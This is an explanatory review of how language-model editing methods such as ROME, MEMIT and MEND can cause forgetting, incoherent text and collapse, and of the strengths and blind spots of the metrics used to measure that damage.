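# Catastrophic forgetting and incoherent text in edited language models, and how to measure them

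## Editing a language model and the two ways it can fail

Editing a language model means making a targeted change to it after training, to alter one fact, one body of knowledge or one behaviour and leave the rest alone. A language model continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, millions or billions of numbers set during training, determine how probable each possible next token is. As the model runs, it computes temporary numbers, called activations, from the weights and the text so far. An edit can change the weights or only the activations.

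People edit language models because models learn some facts wrong, other facts go out of date, and retraining is expensive. Further training on the new data alone does not work, because the network adapts too strongly to it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) notes that companies tend instead to retrain from scratch at intervals on all their data, despite the cost. Even retraining would not fully remove the need for editing. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) points out that models memorise their training data imperfectly, so some facts will always come out wrong.

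### Facts, unlearning and steering

The most familiar kind of edit replaces a fact, which researchers write as a subject, a relation and an object. The edit changes the object. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, give the example of correcting "Tim Cook is the CEO of Google" by replacing "Google" with "Apple". Test edits often replace a true fact with a false one. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, illustrate their method with an edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. A false target is a harder test because the model initially gives it a low probability.

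ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats one weight matrix in the middle of the network as a lookup table. The activations at the last token of "Space Needle" are the key. The matrix turns that key into a value, another set of activations, which carries what the model has stored about the subject. ROME searches for a value that makes "Paris" the likely continuation, then changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value while other keys produce nearly the same values as before.

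*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes unlearning, which removes knowledge, from fact editing, which replaces it. The material to remove is the forget set, and the material that should survive is the retain set. One possible target is a passage that the model recites word for word from its training data, as in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026). Showing that knowledge is gone is harder than showing that the model gives a new answer. In one case from that paper, the edited model stopped immediately when it wrote its most probable token at each step, but a search that kept five candidate continuations recovered the passage exactly. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) used fact-editing methods for unlearning by replacing the original answers with dummy, incorrect or evasive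 ones. Editing with ROME produced gibberish when the replacement answers were incorrect.

Steering leaves the weights as they are. It adds a vector v to the activations h at some layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and setting it to zero restores the original model. To build v, researchers average the activations over responses that show a trait and subtract the average over responses that do not. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did this for six personas, including a humorous one, in *Steering at the Source*. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of contrasting pairs of prompts to average out noise, and added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

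### Forgetting and incoherence

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of abilities or knowledge that a model had, caused by a later change with a different purpose. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found that simple networks trained on one set of data and then on another drastically forgot the first, even after little training on the second. McCloskey and Cohen called this "catastrophic" because people forget much less. As van de Ven and colleagues recount, Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that training on a second task would do only mild harm to the first, because the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. Forgetting happens because training on the second task alone moves the weights away from the values that suited the first. The network has room for both tasks, since it can learn them when the examples are mixed together.

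Goodfellow and colleagues (2013) revisited the problem in the deep networks then coming into use, in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues applied the term "catastrophic forgetting" to edited language models, and they say they were the first to do so.

Incoherent generation is output that loops, turns to nonsense, loses track of the subject or is empty. Given the prompt "Louis Bonaparte spoke the language", an edited model in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) repeated the words "Dutch language" and wrote little else. Unedited models also loop and ramble. *MixCE* (2023) describes such text as widespread in open-ended writing by models that have had only their basic training. A few bad samples are therefore weak evidence that an edit caused the problem, unless they are compared with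 samples from the original model.

Looping and nonsense can also indicate different amounts of damage. *ShortOPD* (2026) tracked this in a model during pruning, which deletes weights or whole layers to make a model smaller. The model repeated itself more and more as up to about 12 of its 36 layers were removed. Beyond 13, its output became random tokens, and measured repetition fell even though the damage was far worse. N-gram entropy, a common fluency score that drops when text repeats itself, should also miss this more severe damage.

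Forgetting and incoherence often occur together, but they do not have to. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models lost much of their skill at mathematics and coding at pruning depths where the quality of their text was still largely intact. Pruning is not an edit, since it targets no fact or behaviour, so this result shows only that the two failures can occur separately.

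The reverse occurs in steered models. When Izawa and colleagues increased the steering strength, the text became incoherent, yet accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, dropped by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas. Multiple-choice scoring is less demanding than open writing because it only compares the probabilities of the listed options. In open writing, the right token has to be chosen from the whole vocabulary at each step, and one wrong token can disrupt the text that follows.

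Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, measured this gap in pruned models by asking the same questions in both formats. They kept the questions that Qwen3-8B had answered correctly both ways before pruning. After pruning, the model could still select the right option but could no longer write the answer for 12% of those questions in English and 39% in Swahili. The first token of the correct answer had typically dropped to third or fourth place in the ranking. Some of these errors are minor, as when the pruned model dated the discovery of the Azores to "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427", which is less precise but not false.

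Damage so severe that a model performs near chance across tasks is called collapse, but "model collapse" has two meanings in the literature. In work on editing, such as *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), it means the breakdown of one model after many edits. Elsewhere it means the decline from one generation of models to the next when each trains on text generated by its predecessor. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) uses the second meaning and reports experiments that put GPT-2 and SmolLM2 through nine rounds of this training. The process involves no editing, and results about it do not carry over to edited models.

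### Scoring an edit

Suppose that an edit has moved the Space Needle to Paris. Four scores are standard.

| Score | Example prompt | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success (also efficacy, reliability) | The Space Needle is located in the city of | "Paris" more probable than "Seattle" |
| Generalization (also paraphrase score) | To visit the Space Needle, travel to | "Paris" more probable than "Seattle" |
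| Locality (also specificity, neighborhood score) | Pike Place Market is located in the city of | "Seattle" more probable than "Paris" |
| General capability | Benchmark questions unrelated to the edit | The right answer, as often as before |

The probability comparisons come from Meng and colleagues and are lenient. If the edited model gives "Paris" a probability of 2%, "Seattle" 1% and some nonsense token 90%, the edit counts as a success. *SCAN* (2026) is stricter and requires the new object to be the most probable answer. Definitions of locality also differ. *KLOD* (2026) counts how often the edited model's tokens match the unedited model's, whether or not the original answer was right.

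How much damage a test detects depends a good deal on its locality prompts. zsRE, an older dataset, pairs each edit with one unrelated fact from a very large pool. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, by fine-tuning one layer (ordinary further training) on the new fact. Accuracy on the unrelated facts was 23.2%, against 24.2% for the unedited model, so the method looked harmless. On their own dataset, CounterFact, whose locality prompts are about neighbours of the edited subject, the same method lowered the score from 78.1% to 40.4%. They concluded that the zsRE test is not a sensitive measure of damage.

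Tests on neighbouring facts can also miss damage. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), three of five pairings of model and editing method fell to between 21% and 28% on MMLU after 1,000 sequential edits. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout and locality on neighbouring facts looked unremarkable, so only the capability test revealed that these models were useless.

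Those MMLU figures amount to guessing. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, which makes 25% the practical floor of the test. On 400 questions, a pure guesser would usually score between about 21% and 29%. A model that drops from 60% to 40% has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, 20 points out of 35. Averages over several benchmarks obscure such losses because the benchmarks have different floors. *KLOD* averages five, including MMLU, a two-way sentiment test on which guessing scores 50%, and school mathematics problems on which it scores almost nothing.

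### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th token after reading the ones before it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂) + … + ln p(x_N)] )

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25, the natural logarithms of these probabilities add up to −5.55 and average −1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

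Now suppose the sentence is about the Space Needle and its last token is "Seattle". The edit to Paris lowers that token's probability from 0.25 to 0.001. Perplexity on the sentence rises from 4 to about 16 because the edit worked. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the same drop would raise perplexity by less than 0.1%. A large rise on a long and varied text therefore cannot come from the edited fact alone.

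Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to run the edited model on human-written text, often Wikipedia articles, to check whether it can still predict ordinary language. According to *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025), Yang and colleagues found this score effective for detecting collapse during sequential editing. However, a normal score is much weaker evidence that a model still works than an abnormal score is that it has collapsed. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) reported that two models with the same perplexity can write very differently, and *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites a benchmark on which some pruned models lost over 97% of their accuracy on factual questions while their perplexity stayed reasonable.

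The other way is to have a second model score text that the edited model writes. Izawa and colleagues used the unsteered model to compute the perplexity of the steered model's text, and found no clear correlation between this perplexity and coherence. One likely reason is that loops are easy to predict. After "Dutch language" has appeared ten times, an eleventh is easy to predict, and *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity for degenerate, repetitive text. Good text in an unusual style can have high perplexity.

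### Telling change from damage

An edit is supposed to change the model, so a difference from the original is not by itself damage. Evaluators have to decide which differences should follow from the edit. This is fairly easy when the edit changes a single fact, but even then other answers may need to change. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France, and a locality test that included a question about the Space Needle's country would count this correct change as damage.

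Unlearning is meant to remove specific information from a model, so a test that checks only whether that information is gone can give a perfect score to a model that has lost much else too. In one run reported in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, none of the tests could still recover the memorised passages after 100 removal requests, but perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen from 16.59 to 764.01 and question-answering accuracy had fallen from 63.5% to 36.5%.

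Steering makes the boundary between intended and unintended changes even harder to draw. A vector for humour changes the wording of nearly every answer, which leaves few prompts outside the edit's scope for measuring locality. Researchers can compare the edited model with a matched control, a copy disturbed by random noise or a sham edit of comparable size. If the control loses as much performance as the edited model, the loss comes from disturbance in general and has little to do with the edit's purpose. If the edited model loses more, the extra loss comes from the edit itself, but researchers must still judge whether that loss was part of the edit's purpose.

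## What the text of edited models showed: the Pierre Curie edit

Besides comparing probabilities, Meng and colleagues published text generated by their edited models. In their main example, they edited GPT-2 XL with the statement "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", although Curie was a physicist. They made the edit separately with five methods, then prompted each edited model about Curie in different wordings. They also prompted each model about Robert Millikan, another physicist, whose description the edit should not have changed.

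Two of the methods train the model further on the new statement. Plain fine-tuning changes one layer freely, while constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move. KE (Knowledge Editor) and MEND each use a second network, trained beforehand, to predict the weight change that will make the edit. ROME is the fifth method.

| Method | Curie's collaborations | Another prompt about Curie | Millikan |
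|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | Radiation research with Marie Curie | – | An astronomer |
| Plain fine-tuning | With Louis Pasteur, "a physician" | – | Studies "physical and biological aspects of the human mind" |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Developed vaccines | Discovered radium and radon | – |
| KE | Books on medicine, then "medicine medicine medicine" | Discovered polonium-210 | Works in medicine, went to medical school |
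| MEND | Discovered the neutron with Henri Becquerel | Expert in medicine | Works in medicine, studies the immune system |
| ROME | With a "fellow physician", Joseph Lister | Invented the first vaccine | Works in astronomy and astrophysics |

KE's text begins as ordinary prose about Curie's students and books, reaches "he wrote a medicine for medicine", and then repeats "medicine" over and over. The models edited with KE and MEND also described Millikan as a medical scientist, so the edit affected a person it did not name. The paper's figure attributes another sentence about Millikan to plain fine-tuning, but the paper's text attributes it to constrained fine-tuning, which makes it harder to use as evidence.

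Some of the edits worked for only one wording of the prompt. After constrained fine-tuning, the model generated one passage in which Curie developed vaccines and another in which he discovered radium. After editing with MEND, the generated text described him as an expert in medicine when the prompt was about his expertise, but still had him working with a physicist when the prompt was about his collaborators.

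After the ROME edit, the model placed Pierre Curie in medicine across different wordings of the prompt and still described Millikan as an astronomer, as the unedited model had. That description was wrong, but the edit was not supposed to change it. The model also invented a collaboration between Curie and Lister, but this does not show that the edit damaged it, because a model that places Curie in medicine has no true history to draw on and has to make up the details.

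Averages over 7,500 edits show which of these examples are typical. Constrained fine-tuning passed 48.7% of the paraphrase tests, which is consistent with it placing Curie in medicine only half the time. KE and MEND scored 30.9% and 37.9% on neighbouring subjects, against 78.1% for the unedited model, so their change to Millikan was also typical. KE passed 75.4% of the paraphrase tests, so its failure to apply the edit to a new wording was less typical.

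### Essence drift

Another edit changed the developer of Sonic Drift 2, a Sega video game, to Microsoft. Text generated by GPT-2 XL after plain fine-tuning described the game as a feature-rich "Windows 8 application", and text generated after constrained fine-tuning described it as a Windows 10 device. After the ROME edit, one passage described it as a standard for Microsoft Office, while another still treated it as a game, with a new studio developing it. Meng and colleagues use the term "essence drift" for cases where the subject takes on the new property but becomes a different kind of thing. In text generated after constrained fine-tuning to place Liberty Island in Scotland, the island was described as a university campus.

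To guard against essence drift, ROME penalises changes in how the model would continue "Sonic Drift 2 is a" when it searches for the new value. The Office passage shows that the penalty does not always work. After the ROME edit in GPT-J, a model four times as large, the text still described Sonic Drift 2 as a game, which Microsoft was planning to update. The paper suggests that the larger model's greater memory capacity may explain the difference.

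The standard scores don't measure this failure. The edit and paraphrase prompts test who made Sonic Drift 2, and the locality prompts cover other Sega products, but no prompt tests what Sonic Drift 2 is. Meng and colleagues describe essence drift as hard to detect with numbers and easier to notice by reading.

### N-gram entropy and reference similarity

Meng and colleagues did compute two scores from the generated text. The first is n-gram entropy, which they report as fluency. An n-gram is a sequence of n neighbouring words, and fₙ(g) is the share of all n-grams in a text that are the particular n-gram g. The entropy for each length is

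Hₙ = −Σ fₙ(g) log₂ fₙ(g)

and the score combines pairs and triples:

fluency = 100 × (⅓ H₂ + ⅔ H₃)

The ROME paper mentions a weighted average but doesn't give the weights. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) gives them as 2/3 for pairs and 4/3 for triples. *EAMET* (2025) gives the same numbers, but an apparent sign error would subtract the triples. Summing the weighted terms would put varied 100-word texts near 1,300, about twice the published scores. Taking their mean halves the weights to 1/3 and 2/3, which fits the published scores. Readers also have to infer the factor of 100 from the results. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) used the original ROME implementation and reports unscaled values between about 7 and 8.6.

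Consider a text of 100 words that alternates "Dutch" and "language". Its 99 overlapping pairs are of only two kinds, in nearly equal numbers, so H₂ is 1 bit. Its 98 triples are also of two kinds, H₃ is 1 bit, and the score is 100. Now consider 100 different words picked at random from a dictionary. Every pair and every triple is unique, which gives

H₂ = log₂ 99 = 6.63 and H₃ = log₂ 98 = 6.61

and a score of 662. No text of that length can score higher. Normal prose reuses pairs such as "of the" and therefore scores lower than the meaningless list. Unedited GPT-2 XL averaged 626.6.

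The score also changes little when a long passage is repeated. A sensible 50-word passage written out twice scores 564, although half of the text is redundant. *See the Unseen* (2024) objects more generally that the formula rewards diverse words and does not measure fluency in the ordinary sense. The paper was defending its own editing method, which had scored low, but the arithmetic supports the objection.

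Length also affects the score. A 64-word text can reach at most 596, so an edited model that stops early scores lower even if it repeats nothing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) avoids this by scoring 64-token continuations of the same 100 prompts before and after editing. The paper covers models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. One of them, LLaDA, scored close to its unedited value after 2,000 simultaneous edits. This makes widespread looping unlikely, but the text could have become less sensible without lowering the score.

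An average can also hide how the damage is distributed. KE averaged 586.6, 40 points below the unedited model. That could mean every passage was slightly more repetitive, or that about one in 13 was a complete two-word loop and the rest were normal. The score does detect loops when they are frequent. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-J lowered the average from 621.8 to 387.8, as much as if about 45% of passages had been complete loops, and the published examples from that model include "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt" and "pastoral pastoral pastoral".

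The other score, reference similarity, checks whether the text uses words that suit the new fact. It turns the generated text and a reference text into lists of numbers u and v, with one number for each word. The number is larger if the word occurs often in that text and smaller if it is common in texts generally, a weighting known as TF-IDF. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

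similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

For the Curie edit, the reference texts are Wikipedia articles about people who work in medicine. *AlphaEdit* (2024) instead describes the reference as a Wikipedia text about the new object, which here would be medicine itself. The score, multiplied by 100, was 31.9 for unedited GPT-2 XL and 41.9 after ROME.

Reference similarity ignores word order, so shuffling a passage into nonsense doesn't change its score. Essence drift could even raise the score. The references for the Sonic Drift 2 edit are articles about things Microsoft made, so a passage that describes the game as office software may share more words with them than one that still describes a game.

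### The human evaluation

ROME and constrained fine-tuning had almost the same entropy scores, 621.9 and 621.4. To see whether people would notice a difference, Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to read text from models with 50 different edits. For each edit, the volunteers saw three passages in shuffled order, one each from the unedited model, ROME and constrained fine-tuning. They chose the passages most and least consistent with the new fact, and the most and least fluent. Three volunteers judged each edit, which gave 150 evaluations.

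Evaluators were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME as the more consistent of the two edited models, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as the more fluent. Meng and colleagues concluded that ROME causes some loss of fluency that their entropy score does not detect.

The fluency difference is small for a study of this size. If 1.3 is the ratio of preferences, constrained fine-tuning won about 85 of the 150 comparisons and ROME about 65. If volunteers had chosen at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. The evidence is weaker still because groups of three volunteers read the same passages, so the 150 judgements are not independent. The instructions also asked volunteers to break ties, so they had to choose even when they saw no real difference.

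Meng and colleagues published three of the cases, chosen at random. In one, the edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, and all three readers found the passage from constrained fine-tuning the most fluent. ROME's passage moved from the language of the Chinese to the slowing economy and the falling yuan. N-gram entropy cannot detect this kind of change of subject, since the text does not loop. In another case, the edit made the ice hockey player Marián Hossa a baseball player, and all three readers found ROME's passage the most fluent. The unedited model had repeated several times that Hossa had never scored 30 goals in a season. In the third case, each reader chose a different passage as the most fluent.

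### Longer passages and factual drift

Rosati and colleagues extended the test to whole articles. For each edit, the model wrote one article about the subject and another about a closely related person or thing. If the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the second article might be about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. Raters judged on a seven-point scale how well the articles reflected the new fact, kept the facts that the edit had not targeted, avoided contradictions, stayed on topic and sounded natural.

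Human raters read articles for 12 edits from three sources: llama2-7b-chat without an edit, the same model edited with ROME, and people who wrote as if the new fact were true. The edited model's articles scored below the unedited model's on nearly everything except reflecting the edit and staying on topic. But the raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.34 overall. It was 0.55 for whether the article reflected the edit, 0.21 for naturalness, and close to zero for contradictions.

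To cover more edits, Rosati and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate ratings by people and by GPT-4. They use "factual drift" for the loss of old facts that the edit did not target. On llama2-7b-chat with CounterFact edits, the rating for old facts in the subject's article fell from 4.0 without an edit to 1.4 with ROME and 1.6 with MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once. On the standard tests, ROME still scored 97% on edit success and 94% on locality. Across all the edits, the correlations between these short tests and the ratings for old facts were close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.05.

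The paper singles out ROME and MEMIT for factual drift, but constrained fine-tuning did no better on these edits, with a rating of 1.5. MEND was rated 4.0 for keeping the old facts, largely because it had barely made the edit. Its articles scored 1.6 out of 7 for reflecting the new fact. A method that changes nothing causes no drift, so a drift score should be read alongside an edit-success score. Rosati and colleagues also point out that some drift may be correct, since a new fact can make old facts false.

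They read the 20 lowest-rated samples for each method and model, 200 in total. Some were loops or nonsense, such as a biography in which a British politician served as "the Boston 1974". In others, the model left out the spaces between words or kept changing a name, so that Delon became Deloy and then Deloyg. One article placed Milan in Japan and then described Tokyo instead. Another credited the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. N-gram entropy would miss most of these errors, because run-together words and altered names create new n-grams, which if anything raise the score.

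Rosati and colleagues also checked both of the ROME paper's text scores against their human ratings. N-gram entropy correlated with naturalness at −0.57, so more varied text tended to sound less natural. They list this among the positive correlations, so the minus sign may be an error. If the sign is correct, length may partly explain it, because longer texts can reach higher entropy whether or not they read well. Reference similarity had almost no correlation (0.06) with ratings for old facts. This is a weak objection to the score, because it is meant to compare the text with the new fact.

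### Perplexity of generated text and repetition counts

*In-Context Editing* (2024) proposes supplementing n-gram entropy with perplexity. It gives two examples of bad text, repetitive or meaningless, with entropy scores of 538 and 572. Both scores are below normal but not alarmingly low. A 40-word passage repeated two and a half times would score roughly 538.

The second model, which scores the text, finds a false fact surprising, so a successful edit raises the perplexity. *In-Context Editing* therefore uses a ratio:

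ratio = perplexity of the text after the new object / perplexity of the prompt and the new object

In "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", the denominator includes the surprise at "medicine", and the numerator covers only what the model wrote next. The two bad examples had ratios of 6.08 and 39.72. A disadvantage is that the denominator depends on the choice of fact, so a more surprising new object lowers the ratio and makes the same continuation look more fluent.

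The ratio also does not solve the problem with loops. Suppose the second model assigns a probability of 1% to each of the first four tokens of a 100-token loop and, once the pattern is clear, 99% to each of the other 96. The perplexity of the whole text is then only 1.2. This is consistent with the lack of a link between perplexity and coherence in Izawa and colleagues' steered text.

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* adds up the repeated sequences of one to four words in the text that a model writes after the edit prompt. Its worst examples, from a model with 1,000 MEMIT edits, had counts between 114 and 183. The count is easier to interpret than entropy, but longer texts naturally contain more repetitions, and a list of random words gets the best possible count, zero.

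Perplexity catches some failures that the repetition measures miss, and vice versa. A list of random words has very high perplexity, while a phrase repeated over and over has very low entropy and a high repetition count. None of these measures detects essence drift. For example, the sentence that described Sonic Drift 2 as a standard for Microsoft Office is varied, grammatical and easy to predict.

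### When examples count as evidence

Reading the output is therefore still necessary, but a few printed passages can mislead as easily as a score, depending on who chose them. Meng and colleagues selected "representative generations" for their appendix, including the Sonic Drift 2 passages, and shortened many of them. Rosati and colleagues selected the worst. Both selections show what kinds of failure exist, but not how common they are. To measure that, researchers need to fix the prompts in advance, draw passages at random and print them whole, as Meng and colleagues did for their three human-evaluation cases.

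Each passage should be shown with the unedited model's answer to the same prompt. Without that answer, the repetitive text about Marián Hossa's goals would look as if an edit had caused it. The Sonic Drift 2 examples lack this comparison, so a reader cannot tell whether GPT-2 XL could identify Sonic Drift 2 as a game before the edit.

Raters should not know which method wrote a passage, and shuffling the order helps keep them from working it out. Meng and colleagues did both. However, their volunteers knew the new fact, because they needed it to judge consistency, and they rated fluency on the same page. A text that calls Hossa a baseball player may read more or less awkwardly to someone who expects it. Having a separate group judge fluency without seeing the fact would remove this influence. Studies also need to report how far raters agree, since an average naturalness rating means much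 less when agreement is as low as 0.21.

The decoding settings, which determine how a program picks each token from the model's probabilities, must be the same for every model in a comparison. Rosati and colleagues first tried greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. They got much worse ratings and switched to random sampling from the 50 most probable tokens, with further limits on unlikely choices. Comparing an edited model under greedy decoding with an unedited model under sampling could therefore show damage that the edit did not cause. Sampling also gives different text each time for the same prompt, so one continuation per prompt is not enough. CounterFact repeats its generation prompts for this reason.

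Researchers should count separately the passages that show loops, changes of subject, contradictions and essence drift, because an edit can reduce one failure and increase another. They should also report how many passages they read, because a small sample can miss a failure. If none of 50 random passages contains a loop, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 passages without a loop.

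## A single edit that destroys a model

One ROME edit can leave a model unable to write a sentence. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to add the statement "Twitter was acquired by Elon Musk" to GPT-J. The fact was new to the model because GPT-J came out in 2021 and Musk bought Twitter in 2022. When they asked the edited model for a story, it produced "isist" along with part of a web-link tag and a long row of opening square brackets. The unedited model had written about a character called Lily who met a unicorn.

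To find out how often this happens, they applied each of the 21,919 edits in CounterFact to its own fresh copy of the original model. Running benchmarks after every edit would have taken too long, so they measured perplexity on 50 human-written sentences instead and counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. The full set of experiments still took about 43 days on one A100 processor.

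ROME collapsed GPT-2 XL with 77 of the edits (0.35%), GPT-J with 85 (0.39%), and Llama2-7b, a 2023 model with 7 billion weights, with 21 (0.10%). Yang and colleagues also tested MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning, but they report single-edit collapses only for ROME and, in an appendix, for KN. KN rewrites individual neurons, and it often ruined the model.

They then ran benchmarks on the highest-perplexity version of each model. In PIQA, the model picks which of two answers makes physical sense. In HellaSwag, it picks which of four endings fits a passage, and in LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage.

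| Model | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0% | 68 → 179,838 |
| GPT-J | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0% | 50 → 184,391 |
| Llama2-7b | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% | 37 → 7,751 |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 0% | – |

All three models scored close to random guessing. Models with less extreme collapses did about as badly. The 30 edited versions of GPT-J with the highest perplexity averaged 53.3% on PIQA, 25.9% on HellaSwag and almost zero on LAMBADA.

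After the edit, GPT-2 XL predicted text worse than uniform guessing would. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of exactly 50,257. The edited model's perplexity was more than three times as high, which means that on average it gave the correct token less than an even share of the probability. Llama2-7b has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its perplexity of 7,751 was still better than uniform guessing, yet its task scores were just as low. Once a model has collapsed, perplexity is a poor measure of how much ability it has left.

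### The scores that missed it

ROME had been in use for nearly two years by then and had scored well on all the standard tests. Yang and colleagues compared two edits of GPT-2 XL to show how those tests could miss a collapse. One edit changed the maker of Motion, an Apple software product, to Microsoft. The other changed the location of Vanderbilt University's headquarters from Nashville to Toronto.

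| Score | Motion edit | Vanderbilt edit |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on human text | 6,274.74 | 68.38 |
| PIQA accuracy | 54.6% | 70.8% |
| Locality | 1 | 0 |
| N-gram entropy | 612.29 | 642.65 |
| Reference similarity | 69.08 | 43.65 |

The Motion edit destroyed the model and the Vanderbilt edit left it healthy, but the Motion edit scored higher on locality. A single edit has few locality prompts, and a model can pass or fail them for reasons that have little to do with its general condition. The ruined model's n-gram entropy was also close to the ROME average of 621.9, because its text did not repeat much, and its reference similarity was far above the ROME average of 41.9.

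Entropy does detect some collapses. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) show an edited GPT-J repeating a single word, which would give a very low entropy score. They call such edits "disabling edits", a term from Gupta's earlier work on sequential editing.

Averages hid the problem even where a score could detect it. At a rate of 77 in 21,919, the chance that 100 random edits of GPT-2 XL include no collapse is

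(1 − 77/21,919)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

so a researcher who read the output of 100 edited models would have had about a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong. For Llama2-7b, the chance is 91%. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one collapse, the researcher would need to test about 850 edits of GPT-2 XL or 3,100 of Llama2-7b. The human evaluation of ROME covered 50 edits, which gives an 84% chance of no collapse.

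The ROME paper's larger evaluation covered 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL, about 26 of which should have caused the model to collapse. But even if all 26 edited models had scored zero for n-gram entropy, the average would have dropped by only about two points out of more than 620.

Perplexity behaves differently because it has no upper limit. In a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues reported that collapsing edits gave GPT-2 XL an average perplexity of 19,878. If 0.35% of edits were of this kind, they would raise the mean over all edits from about 69 to 138. A reader who saw only the mean would think that a typical edit doubles perplexity, and one who saw only the median would miss the collapses. Researchers therefore need to report the number of collapses and the maximum perplexity as well.

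### Perplexity as an alarm

Yang and colleagues proposed measuring perplexity on human-written text after each edit to detect edits that damage the model. They collected 10,000 English sentences averaging about 23 words. Half came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the rest from six other sources, including Wikipedia, news articles and books. They also made sets of 1,000 and 50 sentences for faster checks.

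The test of perplexity as a warning sign used 23 versions of each of the three models, with perplexities from near normal to about 50,000. The editing method for each version was chosen to produce the desired perplexity. One version of Llama2-7b reached a perplexity of 9,613 after a single ROME edit, and another reached 97 after 18 rounds of constrained fine-tuning. The test then compared the versions' ranking by perplexity with their ranking by task score.

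Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders match. Yang and colleagues report it as a positive number even though scores fall as perplexity rises, so 1 means that every rise in perplexity came with a lower score. Of the 12 combinations of model and task, ten had correlations between 0.85 and 1.00. The other two, at 0.59 and 0.72, were both for Llama2-7b. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations on Natural Questions and SQuAD2.0, two question-answering tests, to scores that reached the floor early and could not fall further as perplexity rose.

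These correlations show that perplexity can separate healthy models from ruined ones. They are much weaker evidence about mild damage, because the versions with perplexity below 1,000 were about 50 points apart. Llama2-7b starts at 37, so the first step up more than doubled its perplexity. Yang and colleagues similarly say they intend the score to detect drastic changes in one model, not to compare the abilities of different models.

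The threshold of 1,000 is also lenient, at about 15 times the normal perplexity of GPT-2 XL and 27 times that of Llama2-7b. In one experiment, Llama2-7b reached a perplexity of only 99.8 after 107 ordinary MEMIT edits in a row, but its score on Natural Questions fell from 18.6% to 1.2% and its LAMBADA accuracy from 68.1% to 49.2%. A threshold set relative to the model's starting perplexity would have detected this damage.

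Some damage hardly affects perplexity. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on 859 facts, starting from the original model each time. Median perplexity rose by 2% and no model collapsed, but locality on neighbouring facts was 10%, against 79% for ROME edits of the same model. Perplexity can therefore supplement a locality test but not replace it. The sentences used to measure perplexity are also all in English, so the measurement could miss an edit that mainly harms other languages.

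### Which edits cause a collapse

Yang and colleagues combined the edits that collapsed at least one model into a dataset of 107, called HardCF. In the edits that collapse GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, as in "Canada is a part of the" or "Minecraft, created by". The new fact can be absurd, such as Spain being in Antarctica, or fairly plausible, such as IBM having created Minecraft.

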